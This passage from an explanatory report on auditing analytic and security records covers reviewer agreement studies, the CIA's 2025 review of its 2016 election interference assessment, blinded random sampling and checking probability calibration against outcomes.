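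Auditors can check for this in a sample of records. ODNI requires each agency to review its reports regularly against the directive's standards, and *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reviewers agree. Fifteen people with graduate training in the humanities graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a form based on the directive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single reviewer's grades was 0.37, which counts as poor. Averaging three reviewers' grades raised it to 0.61, which is just good enough, and dropping the criterion on visual material raised it further to 0.76. A company should therefore have at least three people grade each sampled record and remove any criterion that doesn't suit its records.

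Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement among reviewers, not whether the reports with high grades were correct. Reviewers who know the outcome may also judge the reasoning by it, or have other motives. In 2025, the CIA reviewed the intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. According to TRT World's *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* (2025), the review questioned the "high confidence" in the conclusion that President Putin had sought to help Donald Trump win, but did not dispute the conclusion itself. The reviewers could separate the two because the assessment included a confidence level. CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) also found that one senior official had received the final draft only hours before publication. But TRT World describes the review as part of the CIA director's effort to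 challenge how the agencies had handled the Russia investigation. Choosing records at random and hiding the outcomes from graders would make an audit harder to influence.

Auditors should then compare the records with what happened. Mandel and Tetlock urge intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their judgments, and a security team can do this faster because it can investigate most alerts within weeks. If the probabilities in the records are badly calibrated, the company should correct them, even if the records are well written.
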